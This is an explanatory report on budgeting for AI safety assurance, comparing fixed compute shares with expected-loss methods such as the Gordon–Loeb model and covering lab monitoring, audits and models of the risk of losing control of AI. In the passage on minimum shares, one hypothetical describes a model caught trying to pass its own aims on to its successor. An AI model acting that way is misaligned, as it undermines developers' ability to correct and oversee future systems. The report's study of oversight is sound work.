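# How much should be spent assuring an AI system is safe

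## What assurance is and what the spending question asks

Assurance is work that produces evidence about whether a system is safe enough to use. For an artificial intelligence (AI) system, it includes testing the model before release, auditing the organisation behind it, monitoring the system in use, and writing the argument that connects the results to a judgment about safety. Developers, their customers and governments have to decide how much to spend on it. They can set aside a fixed share of the system's development cost, or they can start from the harm the system might do and work out how much it is worth paying to learn about that harm.

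The term "assurance" came to AI from accountancy. In the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), it means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy a system is. The methods range from risk assessments and bias audits to formal verification, which often uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a requirement. Software engineers put more weight on the argument. Under the international standard for software assurance, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), an assurance case makes claims about a system and supports them with argument and evidence. OpenAI uses the related term "safety case" for a structured, evidence-based argument about risk. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposed that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue certain training runs on the most advanced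 models. It described full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal the company was still working towards.

Researchers use the terms "assurance" and "auditing" somewhat differently. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) say an audit examines what a system does, mostly after deployment and to find what is wrong. Assurance, in their usage, also examines the process used to build the system and continues throughout the system's life. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use "auditing" for something close to what Kim and colleagues call assurance. They reserve "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as how much computing a training run used, and "evaluation" for measuring the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it.

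### Assurance, mitigation and safety research

Mitigation is work that makes a system less likely to cause harm, or makes the harm smaller. The safeguards in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) include both assurance and mitigation. Monitoring is assurance because it detects worrying behaviour. Alignment, which means making a model behave as its developers intend, is mitigation because it lowers the probability of a harmful action. Security measures are also mitigation because they limit what the model can reach.

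Assurance and mitigation work together in daily operation. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff from the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The alert is a form of assurance, and it protects people only if it leads to mitigation, which here is the pause.

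General safety research aims to produce knowledge that applies to many systems. Studying why language models deceive people is research, testing whether a particular model deceives its users is assurance, and retraining that model so that it stops is mitigation. A budget line labelled "safety" may include all three, so it is a poor guide to how much anyone spends on finding out whether a given system is safe.

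Kim and colleagues define assurance more broadly, to include working with the people around a system to reduce its risks. Suppose a test costs $1 million and uncovers a fault that costs $3 million to repair. The organisation has spent $4 million on assurance under the broad definition and $1 million under the narrow one. Either definition works if the benefits and costs cover the same activities. Anyone who counts the harm prevented by the repair as a benefit of the test must also subtract the $3 million repair cost.

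### Evidence works through decisions

Testing an AI system makes people safer only if the result changes a decision to release, repair, restrict or withdraw it. If a hospital would deploy a system regardless of the test result, the test does not reduce the risk to its patients.

Some tests do change decisions. Brundage and colleagues report that British and American government institutes found safety issues when testing advanced models, and that the developers addressed them before release. A more expensive case followed in August 2026, when OpenAI ran internal evaluations of an upcoming model called Astra. The company's highest risk category, "critical", covers models that can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-defended targets when given only a high-level goal. The preliminary results did not establish that Astra belonged in this category, but OpenAI could not rule it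 out, and under the company's own rules that was enough to change its plans. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety testing, paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and slowed work on the model.

Evidence can matter at stages other than release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, use by the company's own staff and release to the public as separate stages, each with its own safeguards. A developer can therefore need evidence about a model months before any customer uses it.

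Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, put the link between evidence and decision into a formula. Let D be a decision, such as "deploy this model", and E the available evidence. The organisation should take the decision only if

Conf(D | E) > τ(D),

where Conf(D | E) is its confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, that the evidence warrants the decision, and τ(D) is a threshold fixed in advance. The threshold is higher where a mistake would cost more. They imagine two hospitals that use the same diagnostic AI and report the same 94% accuracy. One introduced it through a randomised rollout, records every case in which a clinician overrules it, and watches for drift in its errors. The other let clinicians adopt it as they liked and has only the accuracy figure. Srivastava and Sah conclude that the first hospital can defend its decision to deploy and the second cannot.

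That seems right but incomplete. Better records protect patients only if they lead a hospital to act differently, as when the error rate drifts and the first hospital withdraws the system while the second keeps using it. The formula also doesn't set the threshold or show how much the first hospital should have been willing to pay for its evidence. Pricing evidence requires estimating how much better the decision is likely to turn out with it, a quantity known as the value of information.

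A favourable test result also has value, because it can persuade a cautious hospital to deploy a sound system that it would otherwise have refused, and patients then benefit. Some of the effect may come before any result exists. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who expect an independent review may invest in stronger mitigation earlier.

### Who pays, and in what

Developers test their own models, and businesses that use AI may check what they buy. Either can also hire an outside firm. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, with about 12,500 employees and a gross value added (roughly, sales less bought-in inputs) of £1.01 billion in 2024. Far fewer people specialise in the most advanced models. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the dedicated non-profits and government institutes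 employ only a few hundred people full time on that work, and that the non-profits are funded mainly by philanthropy and by fees from the AI companies themselves. Governments also pay directly. Britain's AI Security Institute reports £66 million in annual funding, and the government has set up a separate £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

Assurance takes staff time and a large amount of compute as well as money. A thorough audit occupies the company's engineers and managers as well as the auditors. Compute is the processing capacity used to train and run models. OpenAI says its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, where inference means running a model rather than training it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the company says it will not bill customers for this. The 20% applies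 only to the monitored work, not to everything OpenAI runs. If the monitored work made up a quarter of a company's total compute, a 20% overhead would add 5% to the total.

Assurance can also cause delay. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for the companies that build the most advanced models. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks to a few months and relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide. The second level takes months or longer, and the third takes several years. At the fourth, auditors verify continuously, with enough access to rule out deliberate deception by the company. Costs rise with each level. Computer security offers a precedent for such delays. The UK government cites a survey in which certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out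 because of the expense.

Delaying a system's release holds back the benefit it would have brought in the meantime. If a system would bring $1 million of benefit a month, a six-month test holds back $6 million, even if the tester charges only $200,000. How much of that is lost depends on whether the delay postpones the system's useful life or shortens it.

Delay is also hard to assign to a single budget line. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. During the pause, it hardened its research systems against attack, which is mitigation. It also attacked those systems itself and extended its monitoring, both of which are assurance. The company wrote of "great cost and delays" from the stricter security standards but gave no dollar figure.

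### Expected loss and the marginal rule

To compare these costs with the harm they might prevent, analysts usually estimate the expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size in money. A 1% chance of a $300 million loss is an expected loss of $3 million. This figure is an average. Among a hundred such systems, about one would lose $300 million and the others nothing. If a system could do several kinds of harm, the analyst adds up their expected losses. The total also depends on whose losses the analyst counts. A developer that counts only its own fines and lost sales will get a smaller number than a government that counts injured patients.

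The expected loss does not by itself settle the budget, because no test removes all of it. What matters is how much benefit each further dollar buys. Let s be spending on assurance, and let B(s) be the total benefit it is expected to bring: harm avoided, plus the gains from sound systems that the evidence clears for use, less the costs of repairs, delay and false alarms. The aim is to make B(s) − s as large as possible. If each dollar buys a little less than the one before, the best amount is the point at which

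B′(s) = 1,

where B′(s) is the marginal benefit, the extra benefit from the last dollar. Spend until the last dollar buys one dollar of benefit, and then stop.

Some made-up figures show how this differs from looking at the average return.

| Spending on testing | Total benefit | Benefit of the last $1 million | Benefit minus spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $12.0 million | $12.0 million | $11.0 million |
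| $2 million | $15.0 million | $3.0 million | $13.0 million |
| $3 million | $16.2 million | $1.2 million | $13.2 million |
| $4 million | $16.6 million | $0.4 million | $12.6 million |

An organisation can earn a high average return on testing and still have spent too much. For example, it might spend $4 million and get back more than four dollars for every dollar spent, but only 40 cents on the dollar from the fourth million. It would have done better to stop at $3 million. The high average comes almost entirely from the first million, which caught the faults that were easy to find.

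A poor average can mislead in the other direction. Suppose a laboratory spends $5 million on a test facility that is useless until someone runs a test in it, and each run then costs $1 million and brings $3 million of benefit. After one run the laboratory has spent $6 million for $3 million of benefit, but the next run is still worth buying. This case also shows a limit of the marginal rule. The first dollar spent on the facility brings no benefit by itself, so a laboratory that applied the rule strictly would never build it. Where spending comes in large lumps, the analyst has to compare whole programmes. Here three runs would cost $8 million, including the facility, and bring $9 million of benefit.

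An organisation with a fixed budget may run out of money while the last dollar in every use still buys more than a dollar of benefit. It then does best by moving money between testing, repair and everything else until the last dollar spent on each buys the same benefit. If a known fault is waiting for a cheap repair, the next dollar is probably better spent on that repair than on another test.

### An invented example: hospital triage

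The methods for setting a budget are easier to compare on one set of numbers, so this report uses an invented case. A hospital has an AI system for triage (sorting arriving patients by urgency) and must decide whether to deploy it. The system may have a serious hidden flaw, such as ranking some urgent patients too low.

| Feature of the example | Value |
|---|---|
| Development cost, already spent | $50 million |
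| Probability of a serious hidden flaw | 10% |
| Result of deploying a flawed system | 20 deaths before withdrawal, and no benefit |
| Result of deploying a sound system | $40 million of benefit |
| Result of not deploying | Zero |
| Sensitivity of the available test | 80% |
| False alarm rate of the test | 5% |

Sensitivity is the probability that the test detects a flaw when there is one. Out of 100 flawed systems, this test would catch 80 on average. The false alarm rate is the probability that the test reports a flaw in a sound system, which would happen to 5 in 100. The example doesn't give the test a price because the aim is to work out how much it is worth paying.

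The $50 million development cost is larger than the benefit of even a sound system, but it has no bearing on whether to deploy because the money is already spent. It matters only under a rule that sets the assurance budget as a share of development cost. The deaths are not measured in dollars, so to weigh them against the $40 million, an analyst can use the value of a statistical life, a figure derived from what people pay for small cuts in their risk of death.

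A case like this raises three questions. Should the hospital set its assurance spending as a share of the $50 million, or calculate it from the lives and benefits at stake? What happens to such a calculation when the possible harm is vast, or when nobody can defend a probability like the 10%? Do the developers, businesses and governments that pay for assurance spend too little on it?

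## Setting aside a fixed share of the budget

The simplest way to set a safety budget is to take a percentage of something the organisation already knows, such as its development cost or the compute it controls. For the triage system, a 5% rule gives $2.5 million without anyone having to estimate the probability of a flaw. Most people who propose such rules have in mind much larger systems, the frontier general-purpose models that a handful of companies build. Their percentages also tend to cover all safety work, including research and mitigation, so only part of the money would go to assurance.

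### What people have proposed

The best-known demand for a fixed share came in 2023 from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers, who published it in *Science* the next year. Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that they asked for at least a third of AI research and development (R&D) budgets to go to safety and ethical use. That is a share of money rather than compute, and "ethical use" includes much besides safety testing.

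In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". It disbanded the team less than a year later. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and managers routinely turned down the team's requests for more between rounds. According to Tech Brew, a *New Yorker* investigation put the team's actual share at about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI wrote in 2024, however, that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company, over several years, and that it was still keeping to it.

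The wording allowed that dispute. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant a fifth of the compute every year, or 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year for three years with the bulk in the fourth. OpenAI had also tied the pledge to the compute it had secured by July 2023, so the pledged share of its total compute would shrink as it acquired more. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. If capacity grew at the same pace, a company with 100 units in the first year would have 2,700 in the fourth. Even if the pledge meant 20 units every year, that amount would have fallen from 20% of the company's compute to less than 1%.

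More recent proposals refer to current compute, which avoids that problem. They mostly come from people who want to slow the development of more capable models and need another use for the compute this would free. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests the US government could require each frontier company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The group would start with a safety minimum of around 5%, low enough to be harmless even if companies in effect used all of it for capability research, and raise it once the arrangement worked.

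Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would cap the share of compute spent on capability research, rather than fix a share for safety, and let companies choose how to use the rest. In their example, an imaginary company at first devotes 66% of its compute to improving capabilities, 19% to customers, 4% to classifiers that watch for misuse, and 4% to research that does not advance capabilities, with 7% idle. After the reallocation, capability work takes 20%, customers 51%, and the classifiers and the other research 11% each. They roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay the start of explosive AI self-improvement by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put stronger rules in place.

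ptd (2026) asks for less in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a November 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong. ptd wants companies to commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The share would rise after models reach 205. ptd calls the 25% obviously insufficient but achievable, and values it mainly as a precedent.

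The figure comes from nuclear power. ptd reads two industry sources as showing that safety often accounts for 20–30% of a plant's capital cost. The trigger seems to come from comparing damage. ptd puts the cost of the Chernobyl disaster at $700 billion and the cost of arguably the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3–6 billion. ptd then assumes that danger doubles with every five points on the index, but concedes that this is heavily simplified. Going from 169 to 205 takes a little over seven doublings, which would turn $3–6 billion into roughly $440–880 billion.

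The nuclear comparison supports a fixed share less well than it seems to. Nuclear regulators set safety requirements first, and safety's share of the total cost followed from them. Much of that spending also pays for mitigation, such as containment buildings and backup cooling. The Chernobyl comparison is based on the harm at stake, so ptd's case for a fixed share already relies on the rival method.

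### What developers spend now

Anthropic has published the clearest figure for a whole company. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described how it tracks research automation, oversight of its AI agents and compute use. The company estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI R&D compute in a single week, from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

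Anthropic also warned that its compute share understates its safety effort, because safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The same report describes how Anthropic monitors its own agents. Software flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of the most serious go to human reviewers. Doubling the number of reviewers might improve oversight a good deal but would hardly change the compute share.

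The 6% is hard to convert into dollars because Anthropic's computing bill, which You puts at almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, covers serving customers as well as research. Assuming the July week was typical, safety work used about $300 million of compute in those three months if R&D made up half the bill, or about $450 million if it made up 75%.

The 20% compute overhead of OpenAI's monitoring is closer to pure spending on assurance. But OpenAI also gave up time for safety in 2026. Besides pausing training for two weeks, it put its largest planned training run on hold, and Constantin reported in mid-August that the run had not restarted. Meanwhile, OpenAI ran smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down.

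A compute share would show almost none of this. If a development programme lasts a year, a two-week stop makes it about 4% longer, but the safety line in the budget may not change. The chips that would have trained the model can serve customers instead, and the accounts would then show more spending on customers. Ranking OpenAI and Anthropic by safety share alone would not distinguish a company that paused from one that carried on.

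Outside the companies, the sums are much smaller. Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year. The chipmaker Nvidia has promised British AI safety researchers $250 million worth of computing capacity over five years, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026). That averages $50 million a year, or about an eighth of 1% of Anthropic's current annualized spending on compute. A government institute has no development budget of its own, so its spending can be expressed as a share only by comparing it with the budgets of the companies it tests.

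Researchers can also count publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* sorts the companies' research into safety and other work, and concludes that someone judging Anthropic and OpenAI only on what they publish today might rank them equally. It says the main weakness of its method is that a short blog post counts as much as a major study.

### Why the figures cannot be added or compared

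Most of these percentages have different bases, and they count different kinds of work.

| Source | Figure | Share of what | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Hinton and others | At least 33% | AI R&D budgets | Safety and ethical use |
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023, over four years | Control of highly capable AI; in OpenAI's later account, all safety work |
| AI Futures Project | 25%, after a start near 5% | All of a company's compute | Safety research with published results |
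| Larsen and Dean | At most 15% or 20% | All of a company's compute | Capability work, which the rule limits |
| ptd | 25% | Compute | Safety |
| Anthropic | About 6% | AI R&D compute in one week | Safety work |
| OpenAI's monitoring | About 20% extra | Compute for the work it monitors | Monitoring |

The imaginary company in Larsen and Dean's example could truthfully report three different shares, depending on the base it uses and what it counts. Before any reallocation, it spends 4% of its compute on research that does not advance capabilities. Research of all kinds takes 68% of its compute, so the same work is about 6% of research compute. If the company also counts its misuse classifiers, the share is 8% of all compute.

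The share spent on safety also depends on whether it is measured in compute or money. A team of well-paid auditors who read transcripts and interview engineers may take up a large part of the payroll and use almost no compute. A monitoring system that runs day and night may use a lot of compute but add little to the payroll. So we can't conclude from Anthropic's 6% that the company is a fifth of the way to the one third that Bengio and his colleagues want.

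Anthropic's 6% and OpenAI's 20% also can't be added to get an industry total, because they come from different companies and measure different things. One is a share of research, and the other is an extra amount added to particular operations. Only the monitoring figure is clearly for assurance alone, since most of the others include safety research. The hospital can't use any of these figures to decide how much to spend on finding out whether one particular system is safe.

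### Applying a fixed share to the triage system

Under a 5% rule, the hospital's assurance budget is

0.05 × $50 million = $2.5 million.

A fixed share of the budget doesn't depend on how likely a flaw is or how many people it would kill. With a 10% chance of a flaw that kills 20 people, deploying the system untested would kill two people on average. If earlier evidence had already lowered that chance to 0.1%, the average would be 0.02 deaths. The assurance budget is $2.5 million in both cases, which may be far too little in the first or far too much in the second.

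A fixed share ties the assurance budget to development cost, which is a poor guide to the danger. If another supplier adapted an existing model to build an equivalent triage system for $5 million, a 5% share would provide only $250,000 for assurance, even though the system could have the same flaw and would serve the same patients. A film-recommendation system that cost $500 million to build would get $25 million. A fixed share follows the risk only if expected loss rises in proportion to development cost, and even then someone has to choose the right share.

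One problem with a constant share for frontier models is timing. AI Futures Project notes that companies that limit capability research to a constant percentage of compute gain most of their extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather gain that time later, when a mistake is more dangerous and stronger models can help with safety research.

Companies may also relabel capability research as safety research. Much research on language models makes them both safer and more useful, and a company knows far more than a regulator about what a project is for. AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to distinguish the two kinds of research, so it proposes publishing safety research. A company that used compute set aside for published safety research to improve capabilities would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor.

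But a company that must publish its experiments may keep its best production code out of them, and safety research on outdated code is less informative about the models people use. The group would therefore let auditors approve some redactions. Even with these precautions, its forecasts assume that a 25% safety allocation speeds up capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute directly on capability research.

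Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that still works when companies reframe their projects to get around it. They concede that the boundary is too fuzzy for a perfect classification, so they would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. They point out that the simplest definition to enforce would count everything an AI company does as capability research. That definition would leave no allowance for safety work. Any definition that errs toward overcounting has some of the same problem, because honest safety work with a useful side effect may count against a company's capability cap.

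A minimum share can also work against efficiency. Suppose a company finds a way to catch the same incidents with half as much monitoring compute. Its models are just as safe, but it is now further from its spending target and has to find something else to spend on. The company also gets no extra credit for acting on what it finds, for example by withdrawing a model that it has caught trying to pass its own aims on to its successor. AI Futures Project would ideally have outside assessors estimate each company's risk and hold it below a limit, for example 1% a month. A company could then comply by any method that lowered the risk.

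### Where a fixed share has the advantage

The case for a fixed share is mostly practical, because outsiders can check what a company spends more easily than how safe it is. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published on the website for the reallocation plan, describes how the checking might work. A company would log every job that runs on its chips, including who started it and how long it ran. AI classifiers and staff would sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals, with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects drawn at random from those it did not class as capability research. An outside auditor would verify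 the disclosure.

Dean and Larsen think a company under strong pressure could still get around the basic version of the audit, for instance by misclassifying work or using someone else's compute. They argue that auditors could hold the error to about 6% with extra measures. If that means six percentage points of all compute, an auditor could confirm a fall in capability research from 66% to 20% but might not be able to tell whether a company spent 4% on safety. Auditing may therefore suit large caps and minimums better than small safety shares.

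If outsiders can check a rule, it can also bind competitors. A company that would spend more on safety may hold back if it thinks its rivals won't, and a common requirement removes part of that worry. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that audited disclosures would let companies prove to one another how they use their compute. He thinks nearly any restriction on the inputs to AI research would need such disclosures, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

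A percentage that applies to everyone also gives officials less discretion. AI Futures Project worries that a government could use risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, since nobody could prove that an assessor's judgment was biased. Companies would also press assessors to find their models safe. A compute rule makes breaches more clear-cut and corruption easier to catch.

Finally, a company can set a fixed share without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. People who disagree about whether that probability is 1% or 50% can still agree that a company should put a tenth of its compute into safety. This makes a fixed share most useful as a minimum, since a company that has met it can still work out whether a particular system needs more.

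### Who should give up the compute

Requiring more safety compute leaves open where it should come from. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model of the choice in November 2026. A frontier company divides its compute among capability research, safety research and serving customers. If the shares are x, s and i, then

x + s + i = 1.

The starting point, which Gan calls full speed, is 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. The model covers a dangerous period of development, from AI that can fully automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed this period lasts 18 months, and the company's compute doubles every six months.

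Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over the period, at a pace of

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK).

Here K is the company's total compute, and φ(F) reflects how better models speed up research. The square root means that extra compute has diminishing returns, so halving the share for capability research slows progress to about 71% of its former pace.

The risk in the model is that people permanently lose control of AI. Part of this risk builds up with every month that a capable AI system is in use, and part comes with each gain in capability, however slowly the company makes it. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that reduces both parts of the risk from then on. A regulator tries to minimize the total risk without taking too much service away from customers or delaying any capability by more than 12 months.

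Extra compute for safety can come from serving customers or from capability research. If it comes from serving customers, better models still arrive on schedule, but people get less service in the meantime. If it comes from capability research, researchers have more time to learn about safety before each new level of capability, but the world also spends longer exposed to the risks at that level, and customers wait longer for the finished system.

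Whether the compute for extra safety work should come from customers or capability research depends on what happens to the compute when capability research ends. In the main version of the model, taking it from customers sacrifices less if they would receive more than 63.5% of the compute after that point. If all the freed compute could serve customers immediately, they would have 95%, so the compute for extra safety work should come from their share. If none of it could, because chips set up for training turned out to suit customers badly, they would still have 45%, and capability research should give up some compute as well.

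This answer is sensitive to the assumed split of compute. Gan reports that one frontier company's accounts for 2026 show at least 73% of its compute spending going to uses other than serving paying customers. Capability research becomes the cheaper source once it takes more than about 64% of compute, even if customers could use everything it frees. On those accounts, the conclusion from the 50–5–45 split reverses.

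Gan advises spending early, because safety knowledge gained sooner reduces the risk in more of the months that follow. Compute is also worth less to customers early on, when the models are weaker. So the ratio of safety compute to customer compute should start high and fall.

This result rests partly on the model's assumption that learning about safety depends on the share of compute that goes to it, not on the amount. A 5% share therefore produces as much learning at the start as it does six months later, when it amounts to twice as many chips. Gan also notes that the result can fail if safety research quickly becomes more productive. AI Futures Project expects something close to this, since it puts a higher value on time late in the process, when smarter AI can help. The two positions differ mainly on how much better safety research gets as AI models improve, which researchers could try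 to measure.

Early spending funded by customers lowers the modelled probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a version with a lower starting risk. Both versions limit lost service to about two months' worth over the 18-month period. Letting the regulator also cut capability research lowers the probability by less than one further percentage point.

These numbers depend heavily on Gan's inputs. The model adds the monthly risks to get an accumulated hazard, H, and converts it to a probability of catastrophe with the standard formula 1 − e^(−H). H drops by a little under half when the probability falls from 75% to 51%, and also when it falls from 25% to 14%, so the model in effect applies nearly the same proportional cut to any starting risk. The 75% comes from a worked example by AI Futures Project, which offered its figures as an illustration and described itself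 as highly uncertain. How strongly safety knowledge reduces the hazard is also a judgment. Gan calls the results a conditional scenario built from such judgments rather than an estimate of the real probability.

The model also gives some support to fixed shares. Gan finds that a regulator who must commit to constant shares before learning how safety research works loses little, unless the safety work also speeds up capabilities, as AI Futures Project assumes it does. Gan measures this loss only against the constant shares that a better-informed regulator would have chosen, so the result does not show how a constant share would compare with a budget that rises and falls with the risk.

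## Setting spending by the expected loss

The rival to a fixed share starts from the harm. Let x be the amount an organisation spends on making a system safe, and let L(x) be the expected loss that remains afterwards. The organisation wants to make the total of the two,

x + L(x),

as small as possible. With avoided loss as the only benefit, the marginal rule puts the smallest total at the point where −L′(x) = 1.

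The elasticity of risk puts the rule in a form that is easier to compare with a fixed share. It is the percentage by which expected loss falls when spending rises by 1%:

ε = −x L′(x) / L(x).

At the best level of spending, x*, the slope −L′(x*) equals 1. That leaves ε = x*/L(x*), or

x* = ε × L(x*).

Suppose the remaining loss is $4 million and 1% more spending would cut it by 0.5%. Current spending is then right if it equals 0.5 × $4 million = $2 million. An organisation with those figures that spends only $1 million gets $2 of benefit from its last dollar and should spend more. The rule is better for checking a budget than for setting one from scratch, because the remaining loss and the percentage cut both depend on how much the organisation already spends.

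The rule does not include development cost. Spending a fixed share of the development budget on assurance is therefore right only if ε × L(x*) is proportional to that budget. For a system that costs ten times as much to build, ε × L(x*) would also have to be ten times as large.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

The best-known version of this calculation is in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002), which asks how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. The potential loss ℓ is the dollar loss from a successful attack multiplied by the probability that an attack is attempted. The vulnerability v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm adds no security. Spending x dollars lowers that probability to S(x, v), so the expected loss falls from vℓ to S(x, v)ℓ.

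Gordon and Loeb assume that every extra dollar lowers the probability of a breach, but by less than the dollar before. Enough money can bring the probability as close to zero as the firm likes, though never all the way. They then study two families of curves that behave like this:

S(x, v) = v / (αx + 1)^β and S(x, v) = v^(αx + 1).

The constants α and β measure how productive the spending is.

In the first family, if money is measured in millions of dollars and α and β are both 1, the first million spent halves the probability of a breach, the second reduces it to a third of its starting value, and the third to a quarter. The firm minimises x + vℓ/(x + 1), which gives x* = √(vℓ) − 1.

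| Expected loss before spending | Best spending | Share of expected loss | Remaining expected loss | Elasticity at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0 | 0% | $1 million | 0 |
| $4 million | $1 million | 25% | $2 million | 0.50 |
| $20 million | $3.5 million | 17% | $4.5 million | 0.78 |
| $100 million | $9 million | 9% | $10 million | 0.90 |

In each row, the best spending equals the elasticity times the remaining loss, as the rule requires. The best spending rises with the expected loss, but much more slowly. Between the second row and the last, the expected loss grows 25-fold and the best spending ninefold. Spending a fixed share of the development budget would therefore give the wrong amount on this curve, even if development costs rose in exact proportion to the expected loss.

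In the second family, ordinary spending hardly helps when a breach is almost certain, and the firm may do best to spend nothing. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with $400,000 at stake, protection pays only if the vulnerability is between about 10% and 70%. They give the case of a firm trying to sell one of its business units, where so many people know about the plan that monitoring them all would cost too much. Someone with a very unsafe AI system could also choose not to use it, but the model leaves out that option.

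### The 37% ceiling

For both families, Gordon and Loeb proved that the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or roughly 37%, of the original expected loss. The limit is often lower. In the first family, the largest possible share is (β/(β + 1))^(β + 1), which is 25% when β is 1, 30% when β is 2, and approaches 37% only as β becomes very large. Gordon and Loeb left open whether the 37% limit holds for every curve that meets their assumptions.

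Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved that the ceiling holds for all "log-convex" curves, meaning those where the logarithm of the breach probability is convex in spending. On such a curve, each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before. Baryshnikov (2012), in *IT Security Investment and Gordon-Loeb's 1/e Rule*, also extended the ceiling to a wide class of curves.

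Lelarge's proof is short, and it runs through the elasticity. A convex curve lies on or above any of its tangents. At the best level of spending, the slope of log L is L′(x*)/L(x*), which equals −1/L(x*). Following that tangent back to zero spending gives

log L(0) ≥ log L(x*) + x*/L(x*).

The last term is the elasticity ε, so L(0) is at least L(x*) × e^ε. Since x* = ε × L(x*), it follows that

x*/L(0) ≤ ε × e^(−ε).

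The right-hand side is largest when ε = 1, where it equals 1/e. Spending reduces the loss too little to justify a large budget when the elasticity is low, and when it is high, earlier spending must already have removed most of the loss, so little remains to prevent.

Log-convexity is a reasonable assumption for many kinds of protection. Lelarge considers a set of independent safeguards, each of which multiplies the probability of a breach by some factor. A sensible buyer chooses them in order of percentage reduction per dollar, starting with the largest. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019), a survey of ways to measure security, describes a similar argument and calls the Gordon–Loeb model perhaps the most influential in its field.

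### Curves that break the ceiling

The assumption can fail when money can buy complete protection. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), used the curve

S(x, v) = v(1 − x/b)^k,

which reaches zero when spending reaches b. Take an expected loss of $20 million, b = $20 million and k = 2. The best spending is then $10 million, half the expected loss. The first million removes about 10% of the risk, but the eleventh removes 19% of what remains, so the percentage cuts grow when log-convexity needs them to shrink or stay level.

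Willemson showed that a curve can come arbitrarily close to this 50% while meeting all of Gordon and Loeb's original conditions. He kept k just above 2 and reshaped the curve beyond the best level of spending so that it never reached zero. When he dropped the condition that the second derivative be continuous, he could bring k down towards 1 and the best level of spending up towards 100% of the expected loss. He also saw no reason to think that either of Gordon and Loeb's families describes any real case. This objection matters more than the counterexamples, because the best level of spending depends on the choice of curve, which has to come from data.

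*The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction* (Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021) reviews other curves for which the best level of spending can exceed the ceiling, including S-shaped ones, where the first dollars achieve little and later ones achieve more. Large fixed costs have a similar effect. Gordon and Loeb point out that any fixed amount a firm has to pay before its security spending does anything is added to the ceiling.

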